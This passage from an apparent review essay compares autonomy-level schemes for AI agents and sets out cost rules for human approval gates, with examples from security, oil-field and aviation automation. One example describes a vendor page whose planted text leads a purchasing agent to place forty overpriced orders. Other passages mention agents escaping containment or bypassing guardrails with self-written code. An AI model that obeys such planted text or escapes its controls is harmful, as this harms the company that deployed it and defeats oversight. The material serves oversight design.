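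The ExxonMobil capability ladder includes the same functions, but as successive steps. C1 is mostly perception, C2 adds reasoning, and C3 adds planning and action. This is roughly the order in which software gains abilities, but a designer can't use it to set one function high and another low. RCAgent, the Alibaba system that chooses its own diagnostic tools but changes nothing, would probably be a C3 agent with A2 permission. A2 limits it to advice but doesn't specify how freely it may search.

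The newer schemes also cover cases where a user edits a plan halfway through a job or takes over part of the work while the agent does the rest. The 1978 table leaves these cases out because it describes a single decision. Feng and colleagues use these powers to distinguish L2 from L3. When an agent works for hours, being able to take over may matter more to the user than approving any single step.

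However, none of the four gives the veto window its own level. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes something like it in a four-level scheme that Lassiter and Bent reproduce. In that scheme, the system only recommends, acts if a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts without human involvement. These correspond roughly to level 4, level 5, level 6, and levels 7 to 10 on the older scale. The OECD's list is less detailed than Feng and colleagues' on how people and agents share work, but it distinguishes systems that wait for approval from those that proceed if no one objects.

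Other schemes serve narrower purposes. Soder and colleagues (2025) classify agents by autonomy to help assign legal liability, and draw lessons from Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. The advisory firm Gartner published a four-level scheme in May 2026.

### Whether anyone should build the top level

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, rate agents by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, in order, the model chooses between paths, picks a tool and its inputs, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it creates and runs new code.

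Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Below that level, developers control which code an agent can reach and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could create an unforeseen security breach or a process that bypasses a guardrail. The individual steps might look safe and cause harm only in combination.

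They reached this position by reviewing research, product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and then assessing 14 values such as privacy, accuracy and efficiency. They found that as people hand over control, risks to safety, security and privacy grow, but so do some benefits, including assistance and, if the system is accurate, efficiency. Their conclusion that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" therefore holds only if agents with less autonomy can provide nearly all of those benefits. This is plausible for many jobs, but the review doesn't measure it or compare how often agents at each level cause harm.

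Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the error. The computers only gathered and analyzed information, and people made the decision. The case is good evidence for keeping a person between a warning and an irreversible response, but weaker evidence about agents whose mistakes are easy to undo.

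Mitchell and colleagues also argue that even AGI should remain under some human control. They are responding to some defenders of full autonomy, who say that fully autonomous systems could help explain human intelligence or compensate for human error, and to supporters of AGI, who expect it to help with climate change and hunger.

Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of L5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they name two conditions under which building one might be justified. The first is evidence that user involvement makes the result worse, perhaps because the material is too complex for the user to follow. The second is a closed environment, such as a simulation, that keeps the agent's actions from affecting the outside world.

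The first condition would matter most when nobody can follow the material, but then it is also difficult to judge whether the agent did better alone. A developer could still compare results in work that can be checked independently, such as software that must pass a test. That comparison could show at most that users' suggestions hurt the result, and users might still need a way to stop a particular action.

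The second condition fits Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft and is one of Feng and colleagues' examples of L5. A mistake in the game does little harm. But the agent has to stay contained, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note concern among safety researchers that highly capable agents could escape such confinement. Their test for full autonomy is stricter. The agent's effects must be wholly contained, its capabilities must be significantly limited, and it must be robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what people intend.

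Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions. The bug-fixing agent writes and runs code. If it can do so beyond the limits its developers set, Mitchell and colleagues would class it as fully autonomous, even though a person approves every merge. Feng and colleagues would still class it as L3. The background calculator from their essay would be L5, with an off-switch as the user's only way to intervene, but Mitchell and colleagues would rank it lower because it has one fixed tool and writes no code.

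The fully autonomous AI at Morris and colleagues' top level consults people when needed, but an L5 agent in Feng and colleagues' scheme has no means of doing so. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience (2025)* gives level 4 agents continuous full autonomy that a person can override, and level 5 agents full autonomy in all conditions. So a rule against "fully autonomous agents" would cover different systems depending on the scheme. A regulator could avoid some of this confusion by naming the powers it wants to restrict, such as running new code outside set limits or acting when nobody can intervene.

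## Setting the level by risk

A company that requires a person to approve every deletion by an agent pays for each review, including the many that change nothing. Whether the reviews are worth the money depends on how often the agent is wrong, how many of its mistakes the reviewer catches, how much harm a mistake does and what a review costs. A short formula combines these four quantities, but most risk schemes for AI agents use scores or categories instead because few companies know the numbers.

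### The expected-cost rule

Let p be the chance that the agent is wrong, H the harm if a wrong action goes ahead, d the share of wrong actions the reviewer catches, and c the cost of one review. Without review, the expected loss per action is p × H. With review, the company pays c every time and still suffers the errors the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × H. Comparing the two shows that review before action pays when

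p × d × H > c

Suppose the phishing agent is wrong in 2% of its deletions, the analyst catches 70% of those mistakes, and each review costs $4 of her time. In 1,000 deletions the agent makes 20 mistakes and she catches 14, at a cost of $4,000. Review therefore pays only if each mistake she catches would have cost at least $286. In that case the rule favours level 5, with an approval gate; otherwise the agent can delete at level 7 and report afterwards.

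If the analyst is tired or rushed and catches only 10% of the mistakes, the break-even harm rises to $2,000. When a mistake costs $1,000, the $4 review is therefore worth having only if the reviewer is careful. The agent is no safer to leave alone when the review is poor, so the company may need to improve the review, make mistakes less harmful or take the action away from the agent.

A company can't choose d and c independently, since a reviewer who checks more usually catches more. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this by having AI reviewers check AI-written drafts that contained planted errors. The reviewers caught none of the errors when they couldn't look up any lines, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. In the experiment, a lookup counted as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours.

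With those figures, if 2% of drafts contain an error, one lookup takes three minutes and saves an average of 3.8. Nine lookups take 27 minutes and save 12. One lookup is therefore worthwhile at that error rate, but the full nine-lookup check saves more time than it takes only when the error rate exceeds 4.5%. The detection rates come from just 25 defective drafts at each level of effort, and human reviewers may detect errors at different rates.

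The rule can also apply to single actions if the agent knows how likely it is to be wrong. In an example from *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), a robot that has failed at a task can try a repair or ask a person first. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, useless 15% and wrong 5%. When the robot's diagnosis is right 40% of the time, the expected loss is 7.0 units for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. When it is right 80% of the time, the losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. A robot that overestimates its accuracy will act in cases where it should have asked.

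### Costs the rule leaves out

The rule charges nothing for a reviewer who blocks a correct action. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, asks evaluators to count the correct outputs that reviewers needlessly change, as well as the errors they fix and the errors they accept. If f is the share of correct actions the reviewer blocks and B is the cost of each one, review pays when

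p × d × H > c + (1 − p) × f × B

Suppose the analyst judges 95% of deletions correctly, whether the agent is right or wrong. In 1,000 deletions, she stops 19 of the 20 wrong ones but also blocks 49 of the 980 correct ones, so mistakes rise from 20 to 50. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) states the general condition that sending cases to a reviewer improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases.

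Her review may still be worth paying for, because the two kinds of mistake have different costs. If a wrong deletion costs $1,000 and blocking a correct one costs $50, she prevents $19,000 of harm, at a cost of $4,000 for her time and $2,450 for her own mistakes.

In an earlier analysis, *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) compared a person with a machine at detecting failures. They considered how often each misses real failures and raises false alarms, how common failures are, and the harms and benefits of right and wrong decisions. The better choice is the one with the higher expected value. The rule for approval gates uses the same reasoning to compare an agent working alone with an agent working with a reviewer.

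Sheridan and Parasuraman also discussed criteria other than expected value, which matter most for rare catastrophes. A certain loss of $100 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million have the same expected value, but a company has good reason to treat them differently if the larger loss would bankrupt it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that detection and undo are not enough when a harm is irreversible and larger than the firm is willing to bear. The agent must lack permission to take the action, or the action must go through a separate process with its own authorisation and no agent.

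The phishing example shows why a gate may not be enough. If an agent is wrong 2% of the time and a reviewer catches 70% of its mistakes, six wrong actions in every 1,000 still get through. That error rate may be tolerable when the agent is deleting mail, but not when a single wrong action could ruin the company.

Rare errors are also hard to measure. Lonkar proves that even a test with no errors leaves the upper bound on risk above zero. After 300 correct deletions in a row, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a gate would be worth its cost whenever a mistake would cost more than $571, so a perfect record of that length isn't enough to justify removing the gate from an action that could do $1,000 of harm. The 300 deletions also have to be independent, so deleting the same message from forty mailboxes counts as only one.

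A reviewer's wages may understate the cost of a review, because other work waits while she checks. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds this congestion cost to the price of review. If a team can do only a fixed number of reviews, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* shows that it should use them on the cases with the largest expected saving. The rule also leaves out the harm from delaying the action, which can be much larger when a phishing message is in forty mailboxes.

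### Why schemes add reversibility

The formula has no separate term for reversibility because H already includes it. A wrong deletion might cost $30 if staff can restore the message within a month, and $2,000 if the agent has purged every copy. On the original figures, the agent should need the analyst's approval for purges but not for ordinary deletions.

Risk schemes still list reversibility separately, for practical reasons. H is often a guess, but an engineer can test whether a restore works. Being able to undo an action also helps with mistakes that nobody anticipated when estimating p. An agent's owner can often make an action more reversible, for example by having the agent disable a firewall rule instead of deleting it, and this may justify a higher level of autonomy.

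However, someone has to notice the mistake while it can still be undone. If nobody realizes within the month that the payroll notice is gone, the deletion becomes permanent.

Database engineers worked on a similar problem long before AI agents. *Revisable by Design* (2026) compares its classes of reversibility to a 1987 method for long transactions, in which each step has a compensating step that cancels its effect if a later step fails. Compensation isn't always complete. For example, refunding a mistaken charge returns the customer's money but doesn't repair her credit record if her rent payment failed in the meantime.

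*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the person or system undoing the change must have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. An email to a customer fails the third condition even if the sender can delete it from the server. The paper therefore puts deliberate disclosure to outsiders in R4, the highest of its five classes, even when there is a backup.

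Their experiments also found problems with ordinary undo procedures. Restoring a file from a snapshot erased legitimate edits that someone made after the agent's change. In one database test, undoing the agent's work by dropping a table it had created also erased a row that someone had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so the loss was easy to miss.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) concludes that when teams describe how to undo an action, they should cover its consequences as well as the command. Its example is a software release, which stays public after a developer reverts the local file. The paper recommends more evidence and independent review before actions that are harder to repair.

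Classifying actions this way takes judgement. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft classes for 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 resulting ratings, only 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher than it. Much of the disagreement was about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

Sorting actions by reversibility didn't reduce approval requests in their test either. They replayed 1,209 recorded runs of harmless tasks and counted 1,904 approval requests from a gate based on their reversibility classes, compared with 1,895 from a simpler gate based on whether an action reads or writes. The reversibility gate did catch all 29 attack actions they could identify, while the simpler one caught 18. But it caught all 11 of the additional actions because it treated web browsing as a way for data to leak, so the result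 isn't evidence that sorting actions by how easily they can be undone stops attacks.

Schemes differ on whether reversibility belongs inside the autonomy level. ExxonMobil's A3 includes it, because an action that someone can reverse may not need approval. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates approval, which depends on how people design the workflow, from reversibility, which depends on the tool and how hard its effects are to undo in practice. Keeping them separate makes it easier to notice when only one changes. If the mail system starts keeping deleted messages for one day instead of thirty, the agent's permission stays the same but its deletions become riskier.

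### Levels for kinds of action

An agent's actions differ in how much harm they can do and how easily they can be undone, so one autonomy level for the whole agent will usually be wrong for some of them. The table applies the basic rule to the phishing agent, using invented figures and assuming a reviewer who catches 70% of mistakes and costs $4 per review.

| Action | Chance of a mistake | Harm from a mistake | Expected saving from review | Does review pay? |
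|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search a mailbox | 5% | $20 | $0.70 | No |
| Quarantine a message | 2% | $30 | $0.42 | No |
| Email a warning to all staff | 1% | $1,500 | $10.50 | Yes |
| Buy up to $300 of extra scanning capacity | 1% | $300 | $2.10 | No |
| Purge every copy of a message | 2% | $2,000 | $28.00 | Yes |

Setting a separate level for each action avoids two problems. If the company required approval for everything, the analyst would spend most of her time approving searches. With no approvals at all, the agent could purge mail and write to the whole staff.

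Two of the rows depend on limits outside the approval process. The $300 cap on each purchase must also apply to the total, or the agent could spend $30,000 by making a hundred purchases. Searching changes nothing, but it could do well over $20 of harm if the agent could read confidential mail and pass it on.

One tool may need several levels of autonomy. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) assigns risk to each call, meaning the tool together with the details the agent fills in. A narrow search and a bulk export can use the same tool but expose different amounts of data. By the same logic, a company could let its agent quarantine one message without approval but require approval to quarantine everything from a particular sender.

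The team needs to record these decisions, name a person responsible for each one, and agree on what would prompt a review. A new model from the agent's vendor would be one reason for a review, since it can change p for every row.

### How many actions to review

The basic rule treats each action separately, but an agent can repeat one mistake many times before anybody notices. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that is allowed to reorder supplies, spending up to 50,000 rupees at a time. A vendor puts text on its catalogue page telling readers to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows this instruction and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review.

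Their model finds the share of actions, a, that should go ahead without review. The expected cost per action is

T(a) = c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a)

Here c is the cost of one review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action (p × H in the basic rule), and β measures how much mistakes spread through other unreviewed actions. If mistakes don't spread, it is best to review every action when h is greater than c and none when h is smaller. This is the same as the basic rule with a reviewer who catches every mistake, because the model includes no losses from reviewed actions.

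If mistakes do spread and h is less than c, the cheapest share is

a* = (c − h) / (2 × β × h)

or 1 if the formula gives a larger number. With β at 1.5 and expected harm at 80% of the cost of review, only 8% of actions should go unreviewed. If the harm exceeds the cost of review, all of them need review.

Darapaneni and colleagues give an optimum of 78% unreviewed for a low-stakes agent whose expected harm is "a third of review cost". That figure fits a ratio of 0.3, while exactly one third gives 67%. This small rounding difference moves the share that needs review from 22% to 33%, and a real company's estimate of h would be far less precise. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters "are not estimated anywhere" and offer the model to show the shape of the trade-off.

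They also borrow a result from information security, which suggests spending at most about 37% of the expected loss on protection. This conflicts with the basic rule, under which the phishing review breaks even when it costs $4, or 70% of the $5.71 expected loss. The 37% limit assumes that a company can adjust its spending smoothly and gets less from each additional dollar, but in the example it can only choose a fixed review or none. The limit is therefore more useful for setting an overall safety budget than for deciding on a single gate.

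On its own, the model assigns every action the same risk, so it doesn't show which ones to review. Darapaneni and colleagues add legal limits and the number of available reviewers, and conclude that autonomy should be set separately for each class of action rather than as one number for the agent.

### Scores and risk tiers

Most companies have no estimate of H, so risk-tiering schemes use scores instead. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, published in July 2026, rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity, authority to act, and blast radius (how many people or systems a failure could affect). A single score of 3 puts the agent in the highest of three risk tiers, as does an autonomy level of L5.

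A single 3 puts a system in the top tier, so a low average can't offset one serious risk. In the framework's example, a decision-support system that handles regulated medical or financial data averages only 1.42 but is in the top tier because it scores 3 for data sensitivity. The framework also uses the average, which is meant to separate low risk from medium, but it never changes the result because the low tier requires a 1 on every dimension and any 2 is enough for the medium tier.

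The framework takes an agent's level of autonomy as one of its inputs and produces a list of controls. Low-risk agents need documentation and logs, medium-risk agents need measures such as a kill switch, and high-risk agents may need outside validation or board approval. A company could score an agent at several proposed levels of autonomy and compare the resulting risk tiers. But an agent with regulated data is in the top tier at every level, so the company can't use the score to choose between an approval gate and full autonomy.

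The scores also depend on who assigns them, which the framework lists as a main limitation. Its own example gives agents that make purchases and payments a 1 for authority to act, though the rubric sets a 3 for "full transaction execution authority". A 3 would move these agents from the medium tier to the high one.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) uses a weighted formula instead. It multiplies an agent's impact score (up to 10) by its autonomy score (up to 5), then adds 60% of the result to 40% of a tool-access score (up to 20). A read-only agent with 60 tools scores 9.2 out of a possible 38 and stays in the lowest tier, so a long list of harmless tools doesn't make an agent look dangerous.

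Multiplication can also hide a serious risk. An agent with the maximum impact and tool scores but an autonomy score of 1 gets 14 points, below the 15.2 needed for the middle tier. This result is reasonable only if the agent's supervisors catch its mistakes, and neither the formula nor the TrustX rubric includes a measure of how well they do this.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) defines a tier, T2, in which people approve every material action. An agent whose settings require this approval qualifies for T2 only if the approval log also shows that people examine what they approve.

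### Two ExxonMobil agents held below their capability

Zheng and colleagues describe how ExxonMobil chooses a permission level for an agent. Assessors first rate the agent's capability, which sets the upper limit. They then use the company's existing risk questionnaires to consider potential harm, reversibility, accountability and safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the lowest level, the team has to redesign the agent before deploying it.

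One of the two published cases is a system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. A supervising agent passes work to others that detect the gaps, read the logs and run the repairs. Each of these agents is C3 on its own, but the system is C4 because it can turn a request to "find and fix" gaps into a plan and carry it out. That would allow a permission level of A4, where no person approves individual steps.

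ExxonMobil holds it at A3. A badly run repair could corrupt other systems that use the data, introduce unnoticed errors, or waste computing power. At A3, a person monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can reverse them. According to Zheng and colleagues, it doesn't need tighter restrictions because people can check its output against the original data, its chains of reasoning are short, and its repairs are reversible. They also consider A2 workable, with staff carrying out every repair.

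Reversing an action may not undo its effects. An engineer can reverse a faulty repair to a database, but other systems may already have used the bad data. Undoing the harm then means finding and correcting whatever those systems produced from it.

The other agent advises engineers in oil and gas fields, where staff review about 20,000 unstructured reports a year. It can query databases, read equipment drawings and calculate equipment sizes. Its capability is C3, but ExxonMobil limits it to A2, so it only gives advice. The work calls for engineering judgement, mistakes can endanger people or valuable equipment, and nobody can reverse a wrong choice of size once the part is down the well. There is also no independent record to check the agent's conclusions against.

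Zheng and colleagues argue that a mistake at A2 will appear as a flawed recommendation, which a human reviewer can catch. However, the lack of an independent check makes such mistakes harder to catch. In the basic rule, H is very high, which favours human control, but d may be low. An agent held at A2 can't act on its mistakes, but an engineer may still follow its bad advice.

Zheng and colleagues say the two deployments demonstrate that the framework manages risk effectively, but they report no error rates, rejected recommendations, accidents, review times or comparison with another level. The cases show how a large company reasons about permission, but not whether A3 and A2 were the right choices, which Zheng and colleagues leave to future work.

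### What official rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but an agent that deletes phishing mail would probably fall outside the rule. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it.

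Article 14 leaves the level of autonomy open for most systems, so an approval gate, a veto window or monitoring with a stop button could each be acceptable, depending on the risk. But for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

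These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, which entered into force on July 27, moved the dates for high-risk systems. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

The law can override the cost calculation. Darapaneni and colleagues cite Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions with legal effects on a person. Their model sets autonomy to zero for such decisions, even if review costs more than the harm it prevents. Article 22 has exceptions, including one for explicit consent.

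Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. Under the framework, organisations should assess an agent's risks before deployment, including what it can access and whether its actions are reversible, and limit its permissions accordingly. They should also define checkpoints where a person must approve an action, particularly a high-stakes or irreversible one. The framework comes closer than Article 14 to setting a level of autonomy for each kind of action, but each organisation decides where to put the checkpoints.

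## Setting the level by time pressure

The basic review rule assumes that nothing gets worse while an agent waits for an answer. That may be true when an agent wants to delete an old newsletter, but not when a server is infecting other machines. If a person can't answer before the damage happens, their right to approve or veto has no effect. Urgency is therefore a reason to raise an agent's level of autonomy, even for actions that would need approval if there were more time.

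### Adding delay to the review rule

Let w be the average loss for each minute the agent waits and t the number of minutes before a person answers. Asking first then pays only if

p × d × H > c + w × t

Suppose a security agent classifies a server as infected and proposes disconnecting it from the network. The agent is wrong 5% of the time (p), and disconnecting a healthy server costs the company $10,000 in lost orders (H). The analyst on duty catches 80% of these mistakes (d), and each review costs $4 of her time (c). Each minute of waiting costs $200 (w) because the infection may spread. Review prevents an average of $400 in harm, or $396 after subtracting the cost of the analyst's time, so it is worth waiting up to about two minutes for it.

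At noon the analyst answers within a minute. Asking her costs $204 in total, so the agent should wait for her approval, as at level 5. At night she takes forty minutes and asking costs $8,004, so the agent should isolate the server at once and report afterwards, as at level 7. Asking first at night would save money only if isolating a healthy server cost more than $200,000.

The loss per minute is an average over real infections and false alarms, since waiting causes no loss if the server is healthy. It may also change over time. If an attacker needs ten minutes to encrypt every file on the network, an answer is useful after nine minutes but not after eleven. In such cases, a better measure of the expected loss from waiting is the chance that the answer comes too late multiplied by the resulting loss.

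The delay also depends on how much else the reviewer has to do. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied how many drones (UAVs) one person can control. They concluded that a model has to include the time drones spend waiting for the operator, because these waits could cause the system to fail. The security analyst has the same problem if two servers raise alarms together. If each review takes a minute, the second server waits two minutes, and asking about it costs $404 to save $400. A large attack would produce a longer queue when waiting is most expensive.

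### When nobody answers

The company has to decide what the agent will do if it gets no reply. The table compares four arrangements for the infected server.

| Arrangement | Level on the ten-point scale | What happens if nobody answers | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | 5 | The server stays connected | The infection spreads until someone replies |
| Veto window | 6 | The agent isolates the server when time runs out | A healthy server goes offline because nobody saw the notice |
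| Authority granted in advance | 7, for named emergencies only | The agent has already isolated the server | The agent mistakes an ordinary fault for an emergency |
| Safe holding action | 7 for the holding action, 5 for full isolation | A limited restriction stays in place | The restriction does harm or fails to contain the infection |

A veto window can be better than either waiting for approval or acting at once. Suppose the analyst answers in one minute 90% of the time and in an hour the other 10%. Her average delay is 6.9 minutes, so an approval gate costs $1,384 per alarm to prevent $400 of harm. A team that considered only her usual one-minute response would wrongly choose the gate.

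With a two-minute veto window, she reviews 90% of the alarms, which prevents an average of $360 in harm. If the agent acts as soon as she approves, waiting costs an average of $220 and reviews cost about $4. The company is therefore $136 better off per alarm than if the agent had acted immediately.

Granting an agent authority in advance lets people make the decision when they are not in a hurry. The security team might let the agent isolate any server that is encrypting files and contacting a known attacker's address. The team then makes one decision for all such cases, and the agent has to recognise when a case fits. An attacker could fake these signs to make the agent shut down the company's own servers, so the team might also limit it to three isolations an hour without approval.

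A safe holding action makes waiting cheaper. The agent could block the server's connections to other company machines while still letting customers place orders. If this cuts the loss from $200 to $5 a minute, the break-even delay rises to about 79 minutes, which is enough time to wake the analyst. The calculation assumes that the block costs nothing. Otherwise, the company has to subtract the block's expected cost from the $396.

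Some systems cannot stop and wait safely. An aircraft in trouble has to keep flying until it lands, although a machine may be able to land it. The Royal Australian Air Force draws lessons from an autonomous landing system that safely handled a real emergency after cabin pressurisation failed, and recommends clear authority and fallback options for such systems.

### A take-off with one or two seconds to decide

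If an engine fails while an aircraft is accelerating down the runway, the pilot has to stop or take off. To stop, the pilot must have started to slow the aircraft by the time it reaches V1, the take-off decision speed. The standard rule is to reject the take-off if the aircraft is below V1, and otherwise to continue and then make an emergency landing. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions.

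The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and pull back the throttles. A burst tyre or a bird strike can cause symptoms similar to those of an engine failure, and the engine sensor can raise a false alarm. According to Inagaki, aircraft overrun the runway every year after inappropriate rejected take-offs.

Inagaki built a probability model to find out whether the pilot or the automation should decide what to do after an engine-failure alert. The model includes false alarms, pilots who misread the situation or hesitate, and the losses from wrong or late decisions. By comparing expected losses, he proved that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot.

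As Inagaki later summarised the result, the pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1. The computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may be unable to tell whether the engine has failed. Between those speeds, the choice depends on the situation. The server example is similar because a reviewer's judgement is useful only while there is time to act on it.

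According to the proof, the speed at which the computer should always take over depends on how reliable the sensor is, how often pilots hesitate and how serious each kind of mistake is. A designer who accepts the proof but estimates these quantities poorly can still set the wrong boundary.

A better display can help a pilot decide whether to abort a takeoff, but Inagaki reports that decisions were more accurate when authority could pass between the pilot and the computer than with the improved display alone. On a conventional display, "Engine failure" means stop before V1 and go after it, so the pilot has to work out which applies. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, tested a display that showed "Go" or "Abort" instead and found it more effective.

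Aircraft designers also reduce the load on pilots by delaying information. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft reaches about 400 feet or about 25 seconds after V1. This briefly automates information acquisition to a high level, because designers assume the pilot can do nothing useful about the fire until the aircraft is safely climbing.

### Pulling up when the pilot can't respond

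The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) in F-16 fighters covers cases where the pilot may be unable to respond. Hard manoeuvres can make pilots lose consciousness, and disoriented or overloaded pilots may not notice that they are flying towards the ground.

In Inagaki's account, the system first warns the pilot to pull up and takes control only if the pilot's manoeuvre isn't strong enough. He rates this as level 6, one level lower than Parasuraman and colleagues did. The lower rating makes sense if the warning gives the pilot a real chance to prevent the takeover, but an unconscious pilot has no such chance. According to Defence Blog, the system needs no action from the pilot but has an override. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16 and survived because the system flew the aircraft away from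 the ground.

The US Air Force's Air Combat Command says the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. By then, a pilot who was going to pull up has had most of the available time to do so. Few pilots would have a good reason to keep descending at that point, so a lack of response is strong evidence that something is wrong. An analyst's silence at two in the morning is much weaker evidence of whether she would approve an isolation, because she is probably asleep.

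Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. Before the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service, DefenceTalk published a projection that it would save 14 aircraft, 10 people and $530 million over the remaining life of the F-16. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. Both pages are undated, so the totals may differ because they were counted at different times.

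Lockheed Martin and the laboratory developed the system with NASA, so neither count is independent. Counting a save also requires judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is easier to accept for an unconscious pilot than for one who might have recovered a second later. The counts don't include unnecessary pull-ups, so they are evidence of the system's benefits but not its error rate.

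Automation can also help a person finish an action she has already chosen. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded immediately to a ground warning but forgot to retract the speed brake, which slows the aircraft. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash, since a pilot would almost never want maximum thrust and the speed brake together. Automatic retraction would raise the level of automation in action implementation, but the crew would still decide whether to climb.

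*To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) extends the argument to cars and discusses the need for a driver-assistance system to take authority on its own initiative when the driver's safety requires it. Inagaki's earlier chapter adds that car drivers may have little training and may not fully understand the automation, so a design that works for pilots may not suit them.

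### Consent and veto under load

Evidence on whether people do better with consent or a veto is limited. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated UAVs on missions against enemy air defences. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person did two half-hour sessions. They tested four versions of a planning aid, roughly equivalent to levels 1, 2, 4 and 6.

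At level 4, the computer highlighted busy periods and suggested moving the scheduled time for a target. At level 6, it armed and fired the weapons itself if conditions agreed beforehand were met. It gave the operator up to 30 seconds to veto each action.

Operators with the veto version showed signs of automation bias, a tendency to follow a machine's choice without checking it enough. But with the level 4 version, operators who received recommendations and could also request delays became fixated on perfecting the whole schedule. Leaving the decision to a person can therefore use up the time the aid was meant to save.

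This experiment had no level 5 version, so it can't show whether an approval gate would have reduced the bias. Cummings and Mitchell summarise two studies by Ruff and colleagues that tested both consent and veto with up to four UAVs. Consent had significant advantages over manual control, but the results for veto were mixed. In the first study, consent produced the best performance and situation awareness, while the second found no difference. Both studies also set navigation and mission management to the same level, so it is hard to tell which decision benefited from consent.

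Speed and workload may favour different levels. Inagaki describes a computer simulation he and two colleagues ran of the response to a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear power plant. They compared levels 5, 6 and 7 under different assumptions about how reliable the people and machines were. Level 6 had the shortest expected completion time, and level 7 gave the best results for mental workload. Level 5, the approval gate, was best on neither measure. The simulation did not establish how well real operators would notice a wrong action.

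### Changing the level during operation

A company could use an approval gate during the day and a veto window at night. It could also let the level change with conditions, which is called adaptive automation. Researchers at the University of Illinois developed the idea in 1974 while working on cockpit automation. They had found cases where the pilot and the computer each chose a reasonable action, but the actions conflicted.

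Inagaki describes three ways to trigger a change:

- **An event.** The level changes when something specific happens, such as an engine failure. This is the easiest method to build, but the same event may overload one operator and not another.
- **A measurement.** The system monitors the operator's performance or signs of workload such as heart rate. It can adapt to an individual, but people may dislike the monitoring, and performance may already have fallen before the system responds.
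- **A model.** The system predicts when the operator will have too much to do. It can act earlier, but only if the model is accurate.

The operator could instead decide when to change the level, but may have no time to ask for help when they need it most. Inagaki cites experiments that support both approaches. In one, people managed resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves whether to automate another task. In another, automatic switching could work better when workload changed suddenly. In a third, tired people were less likely to turn on the automation when they were supposed to.

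Adaptive automation has reduced workload in air traffic control. *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) describes a 1997 study in which experienced controllers used a tool that predicted conflicts between aircraft and suggested solutions. Their workload increased less when the tool came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on or always off.

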